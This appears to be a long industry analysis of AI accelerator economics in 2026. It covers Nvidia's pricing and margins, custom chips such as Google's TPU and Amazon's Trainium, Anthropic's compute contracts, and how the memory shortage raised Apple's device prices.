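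A lower margin does not necessarily mean that Nvidia has less bargaining power. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25 to make, and more expensive memory then adds $5 to the cost. Nvidia would have to charge $120 to keep its 75 percent margin. If it charges $109 instead, the margin falls to about 72.5 percent, but the profit on each system rises from $75 to $79. Customers have received notice of AI server price increases of more than 15 percent in some cases, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*. Nvidia's customers therefore seem to be paying most of the added cost of memory.

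Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the January quarter, 12 percent more than in the previous quarter, but the January quarter has an extra week. At the same weekly pace, a quarter of normal length would bring in about $121 billion, an increase of only 4 percent. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress raised her growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 to 75 percent. That implies revenue of about $740 billion. Kress was interim chief executive at the time, after co-founder Jensen Huang resigned in November.

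### Tokens per megawatt

Nvidia's main selling point is that its systems produce more tokens from the same amount of electricity. According to Kress, Vera Rubin, the generation that began shipping in August 2026, delivers 30 times the output per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra at a cost per token 35 times lower. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because buyers spend about $25 billion on Nvidia's equipment for each gigawatt of data centre with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. With that extra spending, a 30-fold rise in output would cut the cost per token by less than 30-fold. The figures probably come from different tests, each chosen to show the new system at its best.

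Smaller gains than these would still support a high price. On the August call, Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt data centre at about $60 billion. Nvidia's equipment accounts for about $40 billion of that, leaving roughly $20 billion for the building, power equipment and everything else. At a margin of 72 percent, Nvidia's equipment costs about $11 billion to make, and its gross profit of $29 billion is nearly half the cost of the site.

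A buyer who chooses a cheaper rival still has to pay for the site, which makes Nvidia harder to undercut than it looks. If the rival charges R billion dollars for chips that produce a fraction f of Nvidia's tokens, the buyer's cost per token matches Nvidia's when (20 + R) / f = 60, so the most the rival can charge is R = 60f − 20.

| Rival's output per gigawatt, compared with Nvidia's | Highest price the rival can charge (billions of dollars) |
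|---|---|
| 100% | 40 |
| 80% | 28 |
| 60% | 16 |
| 52% | 11 |
| 33% | 0 |

A rival whose chips produce a fifth less per gigawatt than Nvidia's has to charge 30 percent less for them, and one whose chips produce a third as much could not win even by giving them away. A rival with the same manufacturing costs as Nvidia makes no profit until its chips reach 52 percent of Nvidia's output. These figures leave out electricity, which costs about the same per gigawatt whichever chips use it, so a rival would need still higher output to compete.

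Nvidia's chips themselves have a smaller lead in inference than in training, because generating output depends mostly on memory, which Nvidia buys from the same three companies as its rivals do.

### CUDA and the tools for leaving it

CUDA has been available for nearly two decades, and most of its appeal comes from work other people have done with it. Engineers have written and tuned libraries for matrix arithmetic, moving data between chips and hundreds of specialised tasks. A new model usually runs on Nvidia's chips on the day of its release. A company that moves to another chip has to find or write an equivalent for each operation, tune it, and check that the results are still correct. Nvidia's licence also bars users from translating the output of its CUDA tools to run on other makers' chips.

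Inference weakens the lock-in to Nvidia's CUDA software more than it weakens Nvidia's other advantages, because free tools already cover most of the operations that a finished model repeats. Many developers write their models in PyTorch, which calls CUDA on Nvidia chips and AMD's software on AMD chips, so the model's code hardly changes. vLLM, which batches users' requests, runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others. AMD's HIP tools convert CUDA source code into code for AMD chips, and OpenAI's Triton lets programmers write the code for an operation once and run it on several makers' chips.

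These tools get a model running, but they don't guarantee that it runs fast. In the August 2024 round of MLPerf, an industry group's speed tests, AMD's MI300X chip was about as fast as Nvidia's H100 on a model with 70 billion weights. On paper, the AMD chip could read its memory almost 60 percent faster, which means much of its hardware advantage went unused. Wafer AI's work on AMD's chips suggests that AI coding agents may now recover this kind of lost speed in weeks.

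CUDA matters most to customers who are unlikely to write software for other chips. A hospital group or a small national cloud gains little from a cheaper chip if it has nobody to program it. Kress described such customers as having "no interest in designing their own custom silicon". Developers with the engineers to program other chips still value ones that can serve users by day and train models at night. Lenders also like general-purpose chips, since they can rent out a repossessed Nvidia rack to almost anyone.

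### Whole racks and booked supply

Nvidia now sells complete racks, in which NVLink connects 72 accelerators closely enough to work as one, as well as the networks that connect the racks. The networks between racks matter less for inference, because a finished model can usually run within one rack. But inference makes NVLink more valuable, because the weights of a large model do not fit on a single accelerator and the chips in a rack have to exchange data for every token. Buyers have not cut back on either so far, and Nvidia's networking revenue grew 18 percent in the July quarter, as fast as its data-centre business.

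Selling the whole rack also lets Nvidia collect more from each site. Its revenue per gigawatt was $18 billion with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, then rose to $25 billion and later to $40 billion. Its gross margin has stayed at about 75 percent, so its gross profit per gigawatt has more than doubled. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

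A rival with an equally good rack would still need parts for it. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory, and to $390 billion in October. Inference strengthens Nvidia's supply advantage because it uses so much fast memory. The commitments are also a risk because Nvidia has to honour them even if its customers change their plans, and they help only while parts are scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) says the main limit on new computing moved from data-centre space in 2025 to chip production in early 2026, and then to financing by the middle of the year.

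### Chips built only for inference

Some start-ups have tried to avoid the memory bottleneck. Groq and Cerebras keep a model's weights in memory built into the processor itself, which is much faster than HBM but takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so a model with 500 gigabytes of weights, such as Kimi K2.6, would need about 2,200 chips. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. Its third version holds 44 gigabytes, so the same model would need 12. Both designs can write an answer for one person much faster than an ordinary accelerator can, but each model needs a lot of hardware.

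In December 2025, Groq licensed its inference technology to Nvidia, which also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion. The licence is not exclusive and Groq still exists, but it is now a less convincing alternative for buyers negotiating with Nvidia. The deal may therefore be worth more to Nvidia than the technology alone, because it weakens the bargaining position of many buyers at once.

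The first product from it is a rack called Groq 3 LPX, which Nvidia put into full production in August 2026. Kress said it produced nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best system in a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. But Huang said that the Groq system has much lower throughput and a higher cost per token, and that it suits services that can charge more for fast answers. Customers would add it to a Vera Rubin system, and he expected the vast majority of data centres to use Vera Rubin alone.

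Nvidia's remaining competition in inference comes from Cerebras, whose customers include OpenAI, and from the custom chips that large buyers design for themselves. In August, an analyst asked Huang why Nvidia invests in OpenAI and Anthropic when both are designing their own chips. He answered that many such chips do only inference, for one cloud or one service, while Nvidia's run everything in every cloud. When another analyst asked about Nvidia's share of the inference market, he gave no figure.

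### Comparing the cost of a token

Independent tests of cost are harder to find than tests of speed. MLPerf does not include price, and chip makers choose which results to submit. InferenceMAX, a public benchmark that started in October 2025, is more useful to buyers because it estimates cost per token, dividing the hourly cost of the hardware by the tokens it produces in an hour. It runs the same open models on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, varies how many users share the hardware, and repeats the tests often to keep up with new software. The ranking can change with the speed each user gets, so a single cost figure is not enough to compare chips.

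Around the end of 2025, the research firm Signal65 used these data to compare Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack with AMD's MI355X. Both ran DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, at 75 tokens per second per user. Each Nvidia chip produced 28 times as many tokens and cost a little under twice as much to rent, so each token cost about a fifteenth as much.

The test favors Nvidia because DeepSeek-R1 works best when spread over many closely linked chips, and the AMD servers linked only eight. The gap shrinks when users accept slower answers, because the chips then have more time to exchange data. The comparison also predates Vera Rubin and AMD's own 72-chip rack, Helios, which AMD planned for the second half of 2026. Even so, it suggests that Nvidia's largest advantage in inference has come from its rack design, which AMD can copy more easily than twenty years of CUDA software.

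### A temporary shortage or a lasting advantage

The evidence so far comes from a period when Nvidia could not meet demand. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to 100 percent growth in the next fiscal year, but that supply would allow only about 70 percent. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. If this scarcity is keeping prices high, Nvidia's margin will start to fall once supply catches up with demand, as *Photons = Tokens* predicted.

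Nvidia's margin has stayed high through several kinds of shortage. If SemiAnalysis is right, buyers in 2025 were shorter of data-centre space than of chips, yet Nvidia's margin, excluding the H20 charge, stayed between about 71 and 75 percent. When space is the limit, buyers pay for whatever gets the most tokens out of a site, so the price reflects performance as well as scarcity. But the two are hard to separate, because limited space also makes buyers less sensitive to hardware prices.

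The earlier calculation can be extended to give a rough estimate of the margin Nvidia would keep. Suppose a rival has plenty of stock, the same manufacturing cost of $11 billion per gigawatt and a gross margin of 50 percent, and so charges $22 billion. If its chips produce 80 percent as many tokens as Nvidia's, the buyer pays $42 billion in total for 0.8 of the output, or $52.5 billion for the same output as Nvidia's. To match that, Nvidia would have to cut its price from $40 billion to $32.5 billion, and its margin would fall to about 66 percent. If the rival's chips produced 90 percent as many tokens, Nvidia's margin would be about 59 percent. If they produced only 60 percent as many, the rival would put no pressure on Nvidia's price.

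Those results leave out the cost of moving software, which would protect Nvidia a little. They suggest that the end of the shortage would hurt Nvidia only if some rival's racks had come close to its own by then. That is quite plausible for buyers running inference at large scale, some of which, like Google and Amazon, design their own chips. It seems much less likely for a company that needs one system for training, inference and everything else.

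Nvidia's statements about old chips are in tension. The company calls its systems "durable" because lenders want equipment that earns money for years. But if old accelerators stay useful, they will compete with new ones when supply catches up with demand. If Vera Rubin really produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt, a site short of power has a strong reason to replace its old chips, which would help Nvidia's sales but hurt anyone who lent money against those chips.

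### Who the customers are

In the October quarter, $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest clouds. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. In August, the investor Tunguz (2026) worried that sales to hyperscalers had grown only 13 percent over the previous quarter, against 25 percent for everyone else. In the October quarter, hyperscaler sales grew faster than the rest, by about 23 percent against 18 percent.

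Nvidia's customers are less varied than the split makes them look. Hyperscalers rent some of their capacity from smaller clouds, so part of the $47.5 billion pays for chips that the same few companies use. Model developers also buy through other companies, and in December 2025 OpenAI was still buying through partners such as Microsoft and Oracle (Fortune, 2025). Demand from a handful of hyperscalers and developers probably accounts for well over half of Nvidia's sales.

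Smaller customers are still valuable to Nvidia because they don't have their own chips to fall back on. Nvidia has reason to keep them in business, much as a large buyer has reason to keep a spare supplier. One way it does this is by promising small AI clouds that it will pay for part of a new data centre's capacity if nobody else rents it, which persuades banks to lend. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the cloud's revenue above the guaranteed level. Kress said "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

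### Nvidia's money in its customers

Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in leading model developers, as Kress disclosed in August. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $109.7 billion of shares and other stakes in October 2026, up from $35.1 billion in January, though part of the increase came from rising valuations and not all the stakes are in customers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a site in Ohio where OpenAI will lease 4.25 gigawatts of data centres filled with Nvidia's equipment.

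Critics call this circular because Nvidia's money can come back as orders for its chips. Futuriom's *NVIDIA Slams AI Bubble Talk, Market Talks Back* (2025) quotes Michael Hutchens, founder of the financial modelling firm Modano, who said that anyone who takes Nvidia's results as proof against a bubble does not understand these relationships. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI is one example, though it was still unsigned a month later.

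This could explain at most about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue in the nine months to October 2026, which was $293.7 billion. To reach that share, the developers would have had to receive all of the $50 billion in that period and spend it all on Nvidia's chips. The true share must be lower, since Nvidia made some of the investments earlier and developers have other expenses.

Future sales depend more on Nvidia's financial support for customers. Kress expects developers that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to provide roughly a quarter of its business next year, which would be about $185 billion on her latest growth forecast. Most of this support consists of guarantees rather than cash, so Nvidia would pay only if a customer failed to. The orders are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies that can borrow on their own.

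Nvidia's investments in its customers could also hide a price cut. If Nvidia sells chips that cost $25 to make for $100, and pays the buyer $20 for shares worth only $12, it has really charged $92, and its margin is 73 percent instead of 75. Accounting rules require a seller to subtract such an overpayment from its revenue, but people can disagree about the fair price of a fast-growing private company. Longer payment terms are a more visible concession. Customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45, and the October accounts imply about 64. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, the increase from 45 to 64 days is worth only about a quarter of a percent of the price.

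Spending by the public and by businesses is better evidence of demand, because the money does not originate with Nvidia. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter came from customers paying to use its models. Hyperscalers can pay for much of their equipment out of existing profits. When analysts asked in February whether the hyperscalers' spending could last, Huang replied that computing and revenue were now essentially the same thing (Gerut, 2026). This holds as long as users keep buying the tokens each new data centre can produce. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter shows that fast-growing sales do not always cover the computing bill.

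The Ohio guarantee is the largest single bet that this will continue. It takes effect in phases from fiscal 2029 and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent over 20 years. Kress called the risk limited because Nvidia could move its equipment to other customers. That is probably true if only OpenAI runs into trouble. But if OpenAI failed because people were buying fewer tokens than expected, Nvidia would be looking for a new tenant while other data centres also stood empty.

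## Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium: large buyers with their own chips

Nvidia's largest customers have the most to gain from avoiding its margin of about 75 percent. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design accelerators for their own data centres, and Google and Amazon also supply theirs to other companies, including some of their rivals. It is hard to tell whether these chips have cost Nvidia much.

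### When a custom chip pays for itself

A company that designs its own chip stops paying a supplier's margin on every unit and pays a large fixed bill instead. The bill covers the chip engineers, the test versions and the programmers who write the software that Nvidia supplies through CUDA. The project pays off once the company uses enough chips:

**break-even volume = fixed design cost ÷ saving per unit**

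Nvidia charges about $40 billion for the Vera Rubin equipment for one gigawatt of data centre, and spends about $11 billion making it. If a cloud company can have its own equipment made for the same $11 billion, and pays another $7 billion to a partner that helps with the design (Google's is Broadcom, an American chip company), it spends $18 billion per gigawatt and saves $22 billion. If the design costs $2 billion, the company recovers that cost after 2 ÷ 22 = 0.09 gigawatts, which is fewer than 100,000 of Google's current chips. The design and partner costs are guesses, since companies rarely publish them.

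The calculation assumes that the custom chip is as good as Nvidia's, but it usually isn't. If it produces only a fraction f of the tokens per gigawatt that Nvidia's chip does, the company needs 1/f gigawatts to match one gigawatt of Nvidia chips, and each gigawatt also needs about $20 billion of buildings and power equipment. Matching a $60 billion Nvidia site then costs (20 + 18) / f billion dollars.

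| Custom chip's output per gigawatt, compared with Nvidia's | Cost of matching one Nvidia gigawatt (billions of dollars) | Saving (billions of dollars) | Break-even if the design costs $2 billion | Break-even if the design costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38 | 22 | 0.09 GW | 0.23 GW |
| 80% | 47.5 | 12.5 | 0.16 GW | 0.40 GW |
| 70% | 54.3 | 5.7 | 0.35 GW | 0.88 GW |
| 65% | 58.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 GW | 3.3 GW |
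| 60% | 63.3 | none | never | never |

The quality of the chip matters much more than the cost of designing it. If the chip's output falls from 80 to 65 percent of Nvidia's, the break-even volume rises eightfold, and below about 63 percent no volume is large enough to break even. A company that needs only 50 megawatts could not recover a $2 billion design cost even with a chip as good as Nvidia's.

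Everyday inference helps a large company reach the volume needed to justify designing its own chip, and the software is easier to write when the chip only has to run the company's own models.

A custom chip can look less worthwhile if it pushes Nvidia to cut prices, even though its owner benefits from the cut. If Nvidia responded by lowering its price from $40 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, the savings from a custom chip with 80 percent of Nvidia's output would fall from $12.5 billion to $2.5 billion per gigawatt. But the company would also save $10 billion on every gigawatt it still bought from Nvidia, a saving that would not appear in the chip team's accounts.

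### Google's TPU, from voice search to a product

Google designed its first TPU for its own services. In 2013 its engineers worked out that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition models would double the computing its data centres had to do. The first TPU went into service in 2015 and did only inference. Later generations could train models too, and in 2018 Google began renting them to cloud customers.

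Outside customers spread the design cost over more chips, but they may also be competitors. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, has become the largest known outside user. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt to come online in 2026. A second agreement, which also included Broadcom, followed in April 2026. Its size is unclear, as Penchan, who tracks these deals on a personal site, found it reported as "multiple gigawatts", about 3.5 gigawatts and 5 gigawatts in different places.

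According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. Anthropic also expects to take more TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

Outsiders pay more for TPUs than Google does. Epoch AI counts roughly $35 billion of debt raised to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic, so the price is probably below $35 billion per gigawatt. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a TPU would have to produce 83 percent as many tokens per gigawatt as Vera Rubin to cost the same per token. Google and Broadcom seem to keep a good part of the saving from avoiding Nvidia's margin, which makes sense when their customers' main alternative is Nvidia.

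Meta may be another customer. The press reported in November 2025 that Meta was in talks to rent TPUs from Google's cloud in 2026 and install them in its own data centres from 2027, at a cost of billions of dollars. Supplying TPUs for a customer's own data centres would be a bigger step for Google than renting them out, because it would put Google in the same business as Nvidia.

By late 2026 Google was selling TPU systems on a large scale. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the cloud division's revenue reached $30.7 billion in the third quarter, with sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth. Thomas Kurian, who runs the division, stressed that customers buy the software, storage and networking along with the chips, much as Nvidia's customers buy a whole rack. In September he told investors that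 Google's TPU sales were twice those of the nearest rival cloud company, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Growth from selling systems may be less steady than growth from renting them, because each sale brings in revenue only once.

### Trainium, and the chips at Microsoft and Meta

Amazon's Trainium comes from Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015. Trainium depends heavily on Anthropic. Amazon and Anthropic launched Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, and their engineers talk almost daily about the design of later generations, according to Amazon. SemiAnalysis expected the largest campus to hold just under a million of the chips.

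In April 2026 Anthropic committed to run its models on Trainium for the next decade and to pay at least $110 billion by April 2036. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and more later. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the chips offer high performance "at significantly lower cost", though Amazon has an interest in saying so.

Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic's $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* argues that the deal turns Anthropic into a co-developer of Trainium. Trainium4, for example, is meant to have four times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, which would suit inference well. Anthropic gets a chip that fits its models, but leaving becomes more expensive, and Amazon can sell the improved chip to Anthropic's competitors.

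Microsoft and Meta are some way behind as suppliers. Microsoft introduced its first accelerator, Maia, in 2023 and an inference chip, Maia 200, in January 2026, yet it agreed to supply Anthropic with Nvidia's chips. Meta first used its MTIA chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. A custom chip should recover its cost soonest on this kind of inference, which Meta runs on a very large scale with models it controls. For large language models, Meta has relied mainly on other companies' chips, which would explain its interest in TPUs.

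### What a second source does to Nvidia's price

A buyer whose custom chip produces 80 percent of Nvidia's output can match a gigawatt of Nvidia's equipment for $47.5 billion, including the site. Since the site for Nvidia's equipment costs $20 billion, the buyer has no reason to pay Nvidia more than $27.5 billion, a price that would cut Nvidia's margin to 60 percent. Nvidia still charges about $40 billion for the equipment.

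A cloud company's own chips limit what Nvidia can charge it only if the company can get another gigawatt of them. If it already uses every custom chip its manufacturers can deliver, those chips reduce the number of Nvidia chips it needs but don't lower the price of the ones it still buys. This fits the 2026 accounts, in which TPU sales boomed and Nvidia's margin barely moved.

Sale terms have changed more than prices. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. AMD later offered up to $5 billion as part of a deal for up to two gigawatts of its chips from 2027. Suppliers seem to be competing for Anthropic's business, as they should when a customer has a credible second source.

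However, these investments were probably not disguised discounts on chips, made by overpaying for shares. Part of Nvidia's money went into Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, which the Singaporean fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led at a valuation of $380 billion. GIC and Coatue had no chips to sell, so the price was presumably fair. By June the valuation was $965 billion.

Amazon did even better. Fortune (2026) reports that the $8 billion Amazon had put into Anthropic since 2023 was worth about $74 billion on paper in April. To make that $66 billion gain by selling computing, Amazon would need a 60 percent margin on the entire minimum Anthropic has committed to spend over ten years. Anthropic's suppliers have therefore made much of their return on its shares, in addition to what they charge for computing.

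### Anthropic's contracts and its third quarter

Anthropic is the best test of these ideas because it runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the company spent years building software that sends each job to a suitable chip. Its total commitments have since grown to $895.4 billion. The largest commitments in the filing, apart from leases for its own sites, are with other technology companies.

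| Supplier | Chips | Amount (billions of dollars) | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | up to 120.5 | May 2026 to 2029 |
| Amazon | mainly Trainium | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 |

Having several suppliers did not protect Anthropic from the shortage. Its computing bill rose 77 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 percent to $17 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors the short-term capacity behind its $567 million operating loss "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts.

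Computing took 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter and 58 percent in the third, which allows a rough estimate of that premium. At the second-quarter ratio, the third-quarter computing bill would have been $8.2 billion, $1.7 billion less than it was. That difference is three times the loss. If all of it was a premium on the $5 billion of short-term computing, Anthropic paid about 50 percent more for that computing than it would have under long contracts. Some of the difference may instead be extra research, so the premium could be smaller.

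The loss also had a cause unrelated to chips. Anthropic recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations, and without them it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Before these charges and share-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19 percent in the previous quarter to 15 percent, which is a better measure of what the shortage cost.

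*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to research and training. Anthropic could probably have avoided some of the expensive purchases by delaying research, at the risk of falling behind other developers.

Using several chip families got Anthropic more computing, but apparently not at a lower price. Its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and it probably could not have served that demand through one supplier. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for its coding and office products took the company by surprise. Having underestimated its needs, Anthropic probably had to buy whatever capacity was left at the asking price.

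Nvidia's chips were probably a large part of what was left. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, already had chips and rents them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a SpaceX contract worth $1.25 billion a month that either side can cancel. If Anthropic counted the contract as short-term and paid the full rate all quarter, it would make up $3.75 billion of the $5 billion. Many companies own Nvidia chips and can sublet them at short notice, whereas customers get TPUs and Trainium through Google and Amazon. This makes Nvidia's chips the natural choice for buyers who need capacity urgently, which is when sellers can charge the most.

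Long contracts let Anthropic avoid the premium, but they weaken its bargaining position later. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly over the contracts, that is about $34 billion a year, close to Anthropic's total computing bill in the third quarter, which was $39 billion at an annual rate. If Anthropic stopped growing, it would have little spending left to move between suppliers, but if it keeps growing, it can still make them compete for the additional business.

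Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Some of the benefit of cheaper computing is therefore reaching customers, while Anthropic's own costs are fixed for years.

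Anthropic can afford this for now. In September it had about $147 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit, about twice the commitments due in the following 12 months. Its November share sale raised roughly $79 billion more before fees, based on the price and number of shares announced in Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computers inside for $125.2 billion over five years. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out* mentions reports of talks to buy MatX, a chip start-up founded by former TPU engineers. The source is weak, but the purchase would make sense at Anthropic's size. Broadcom has told investors to expect demand from Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and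 10 in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). At that scale, even a chip with 65 percent of Nvidia's output would recover a $5 billion design cost.

### Who still earns when a custom chip replaces a GPU

Replacing Nvidia's chips removes Nvidia's margin but leaves most of the supply chain unchanged. In the example, $11 billion of the $40 billion price of a gigawatt of Nvidia chips pays for manufacturing. A gigawatt of custom chips also costs $11 billion to make, so TSMC and the memory makers earn as much as before. Broadcom gets $7 billion, and the remaining $22 billion stays with the cloud company or goes to its customers.

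TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced Nvidia, TPU and Trainium chips, and all of them need high-bandwidth memory from Micron, Samsung or SK Hynix. This is an important reason why a second chip supplier helps so little in a shortage, since a buyer that leaves Nvidia for Google still depends on the same factories. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the three memory makers have also bought shares in Anthropic, so they benefit from its growth as well as from the chips it uses.

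Broadcom also earns money from lending. At the $18 billion per gigawatt assumed above, the 10 gigawatts expected for 2028 would cost $180 billion, more than twice Anthropic's current yearly revenue, so somebody has to provide credit. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for its chips. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying in cash. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. The rate rises to 13 percent for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement.

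Broadcom has also agreed to support much of the separate debt on Anthropic's TPU systems if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom therefore faces much the same risk as Nvidia does with its guarantee for OpenAI's site in Ohio.

### Google at every layer

Google operates at every layer, from chips to phones, so it has a good alternative in each negotiation. If Anthropic refuses its price for a TPU, Google can use the chip for Gemini or Search, or sell it to someone else. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

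Distribution makes the chips more valuable. Search, Android and Google's other services produce steady requests that keep TPUs busy and spread their cost over many users. A developer without such services has to attract users first. Google also pays to reach some of its users, through default placement on other companies' devices.

Google can also profit when a company chooses Anthropic's Claude over Gemini, because Anthropic may run the work on TPUs and Google owns shares in Anthropic. But every TPU that goes to Anthropic helps a competitor improve. Google evidently thinks the trade is worthwhile, since it has agreed to invest more in Anthropic, with up to $30 billion of that money depending on conditions that include revenue targets.

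*Photons = Tokens* predicted that a company owning everything from the chip to the token would gain the most, and Google's results are consistent with that so far. Cloud revenue doubled in a year and made up about a quarter of the $127.6 billion in third-quarter revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent. But Alphabet's commitments also reached $1.08 trillion (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). In July its shares fell more than 3 percent after it raised its spending plans and acknowledged pressure on short-term profit, even though its cloud unit had a backlog of more than $500 billion in orders, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (*云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价*, 2026). Avoiding Nvidia's margin makes the expansion cheaper, but Google still has to pay for it years before the income arrives.

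Like Google, Amazon has its own chips and a large stake in Anthropic, and it runs the largest cloud business. But its own models have attracted far fewer users than Gemini, so it needs Anthropic more than Google does. Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 19 percent of the $578 billion order backlog that Amazon's cloud business had in September, and no other known customer uses Trainium on the same scale. If Anthropic expanded on TPUs instead, Google could sell it more chips, while Amazon would have to find another developer willing to rewrite its software for Trainium.

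## The memory chip shortage and its cost to Apple and other device makers

A cloud company that designs its own accelerators still has to buy memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and so does every phone maker. For years this hardly mattered to phone makers, but in 2026 data centres bought so much memory that phones and laptops became more expensive, and SK Hynix's operating margin rose above Nvidia's.

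### From data centres to phone prices

HBM and the DRAM in phones are made from the same silicon wafers, so a wafer that a memory maker uses for one can't be used for the other. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Deutsche Bank analysts who called memory production "a zero-sum game". A wafer also yields fewer gigabytes of HBM than of phone DRAM, because HBM chips are larger and some of the stacks fail. A new factory takes two to three years to build and bring into use, so until then memory makers can do little except change how they divide their output.

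Demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can raise the price of phone memory because both are made from the same wafers. Suppose a wafer can produce either 6,000 gigabytes of phone DRAM or 2,000 gigabytes of HBM, which sells for $30 a gigabyte and costs an extra $5 a gigabyte to stack. Making HBM then earns the memory maker 2,000 × $25 = $50,000 per wafer, so it won't sell phone DRAM for less than $50,000 ÷ 6,000 = $8.33 a gigabyte. At that price, the memory in a 12-gigabyte phone costs $100. If data centres bid the price of HBM up to $45, the wafer earns $80,000 as HBM, the lowest price for phone DRAM rises to $13.33 a gigabyte, and the same phone needs $160 of memory. Phone makers pay more even though they are buying no more than before, because the memory maker can now earn more by making HBM.

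Data centres also compete for ordinary memory. SK Hynix's growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from server DRAM and storage drives as well as HBM (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

### Apple's accounts in 2026

In January, Apple's managers told investors that memory prices had barely affected the December quarter but would probably reduce margins soon, according to MarketBeat's *Apple Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. On 25 June the company raised the prices of Macs and iPads. Its cheapest laptop, the MacBook Neo, went from $599 to $699, and a MacBook Air with 512 gigabytes of storage went from $1,099 to $1,299 (Fortune, 2026). In a statement, Apple blamed AI data centres and added, "We have never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly."

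On 30 July, in his last earnings call as chief executive, Tim Cook said that Apple had "reluctantly" raised prices because of "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing" (transcript in Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). John Ternus succeeded him in September, when Apple also raised iPhone prices. On 2 November, Apple (2026) reported its first results under Ternus, with record September-quarter revenue of $114.5 billion and a gross margin of 47.9 percent.

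Refunds of US import tariffs flatter the recent margins, so the table also shows them without the refunds.

| Quarter ending | Revenue (billions of dollars) | Gross margin | Gross margin without tariff refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 111.2 | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| June 2026 | 109.4 | 50.1% | 48.1% |
| September 2026 | 114.5 | 47.9% | about 46.9% |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 154–158 | 45–46% | 45–46% |

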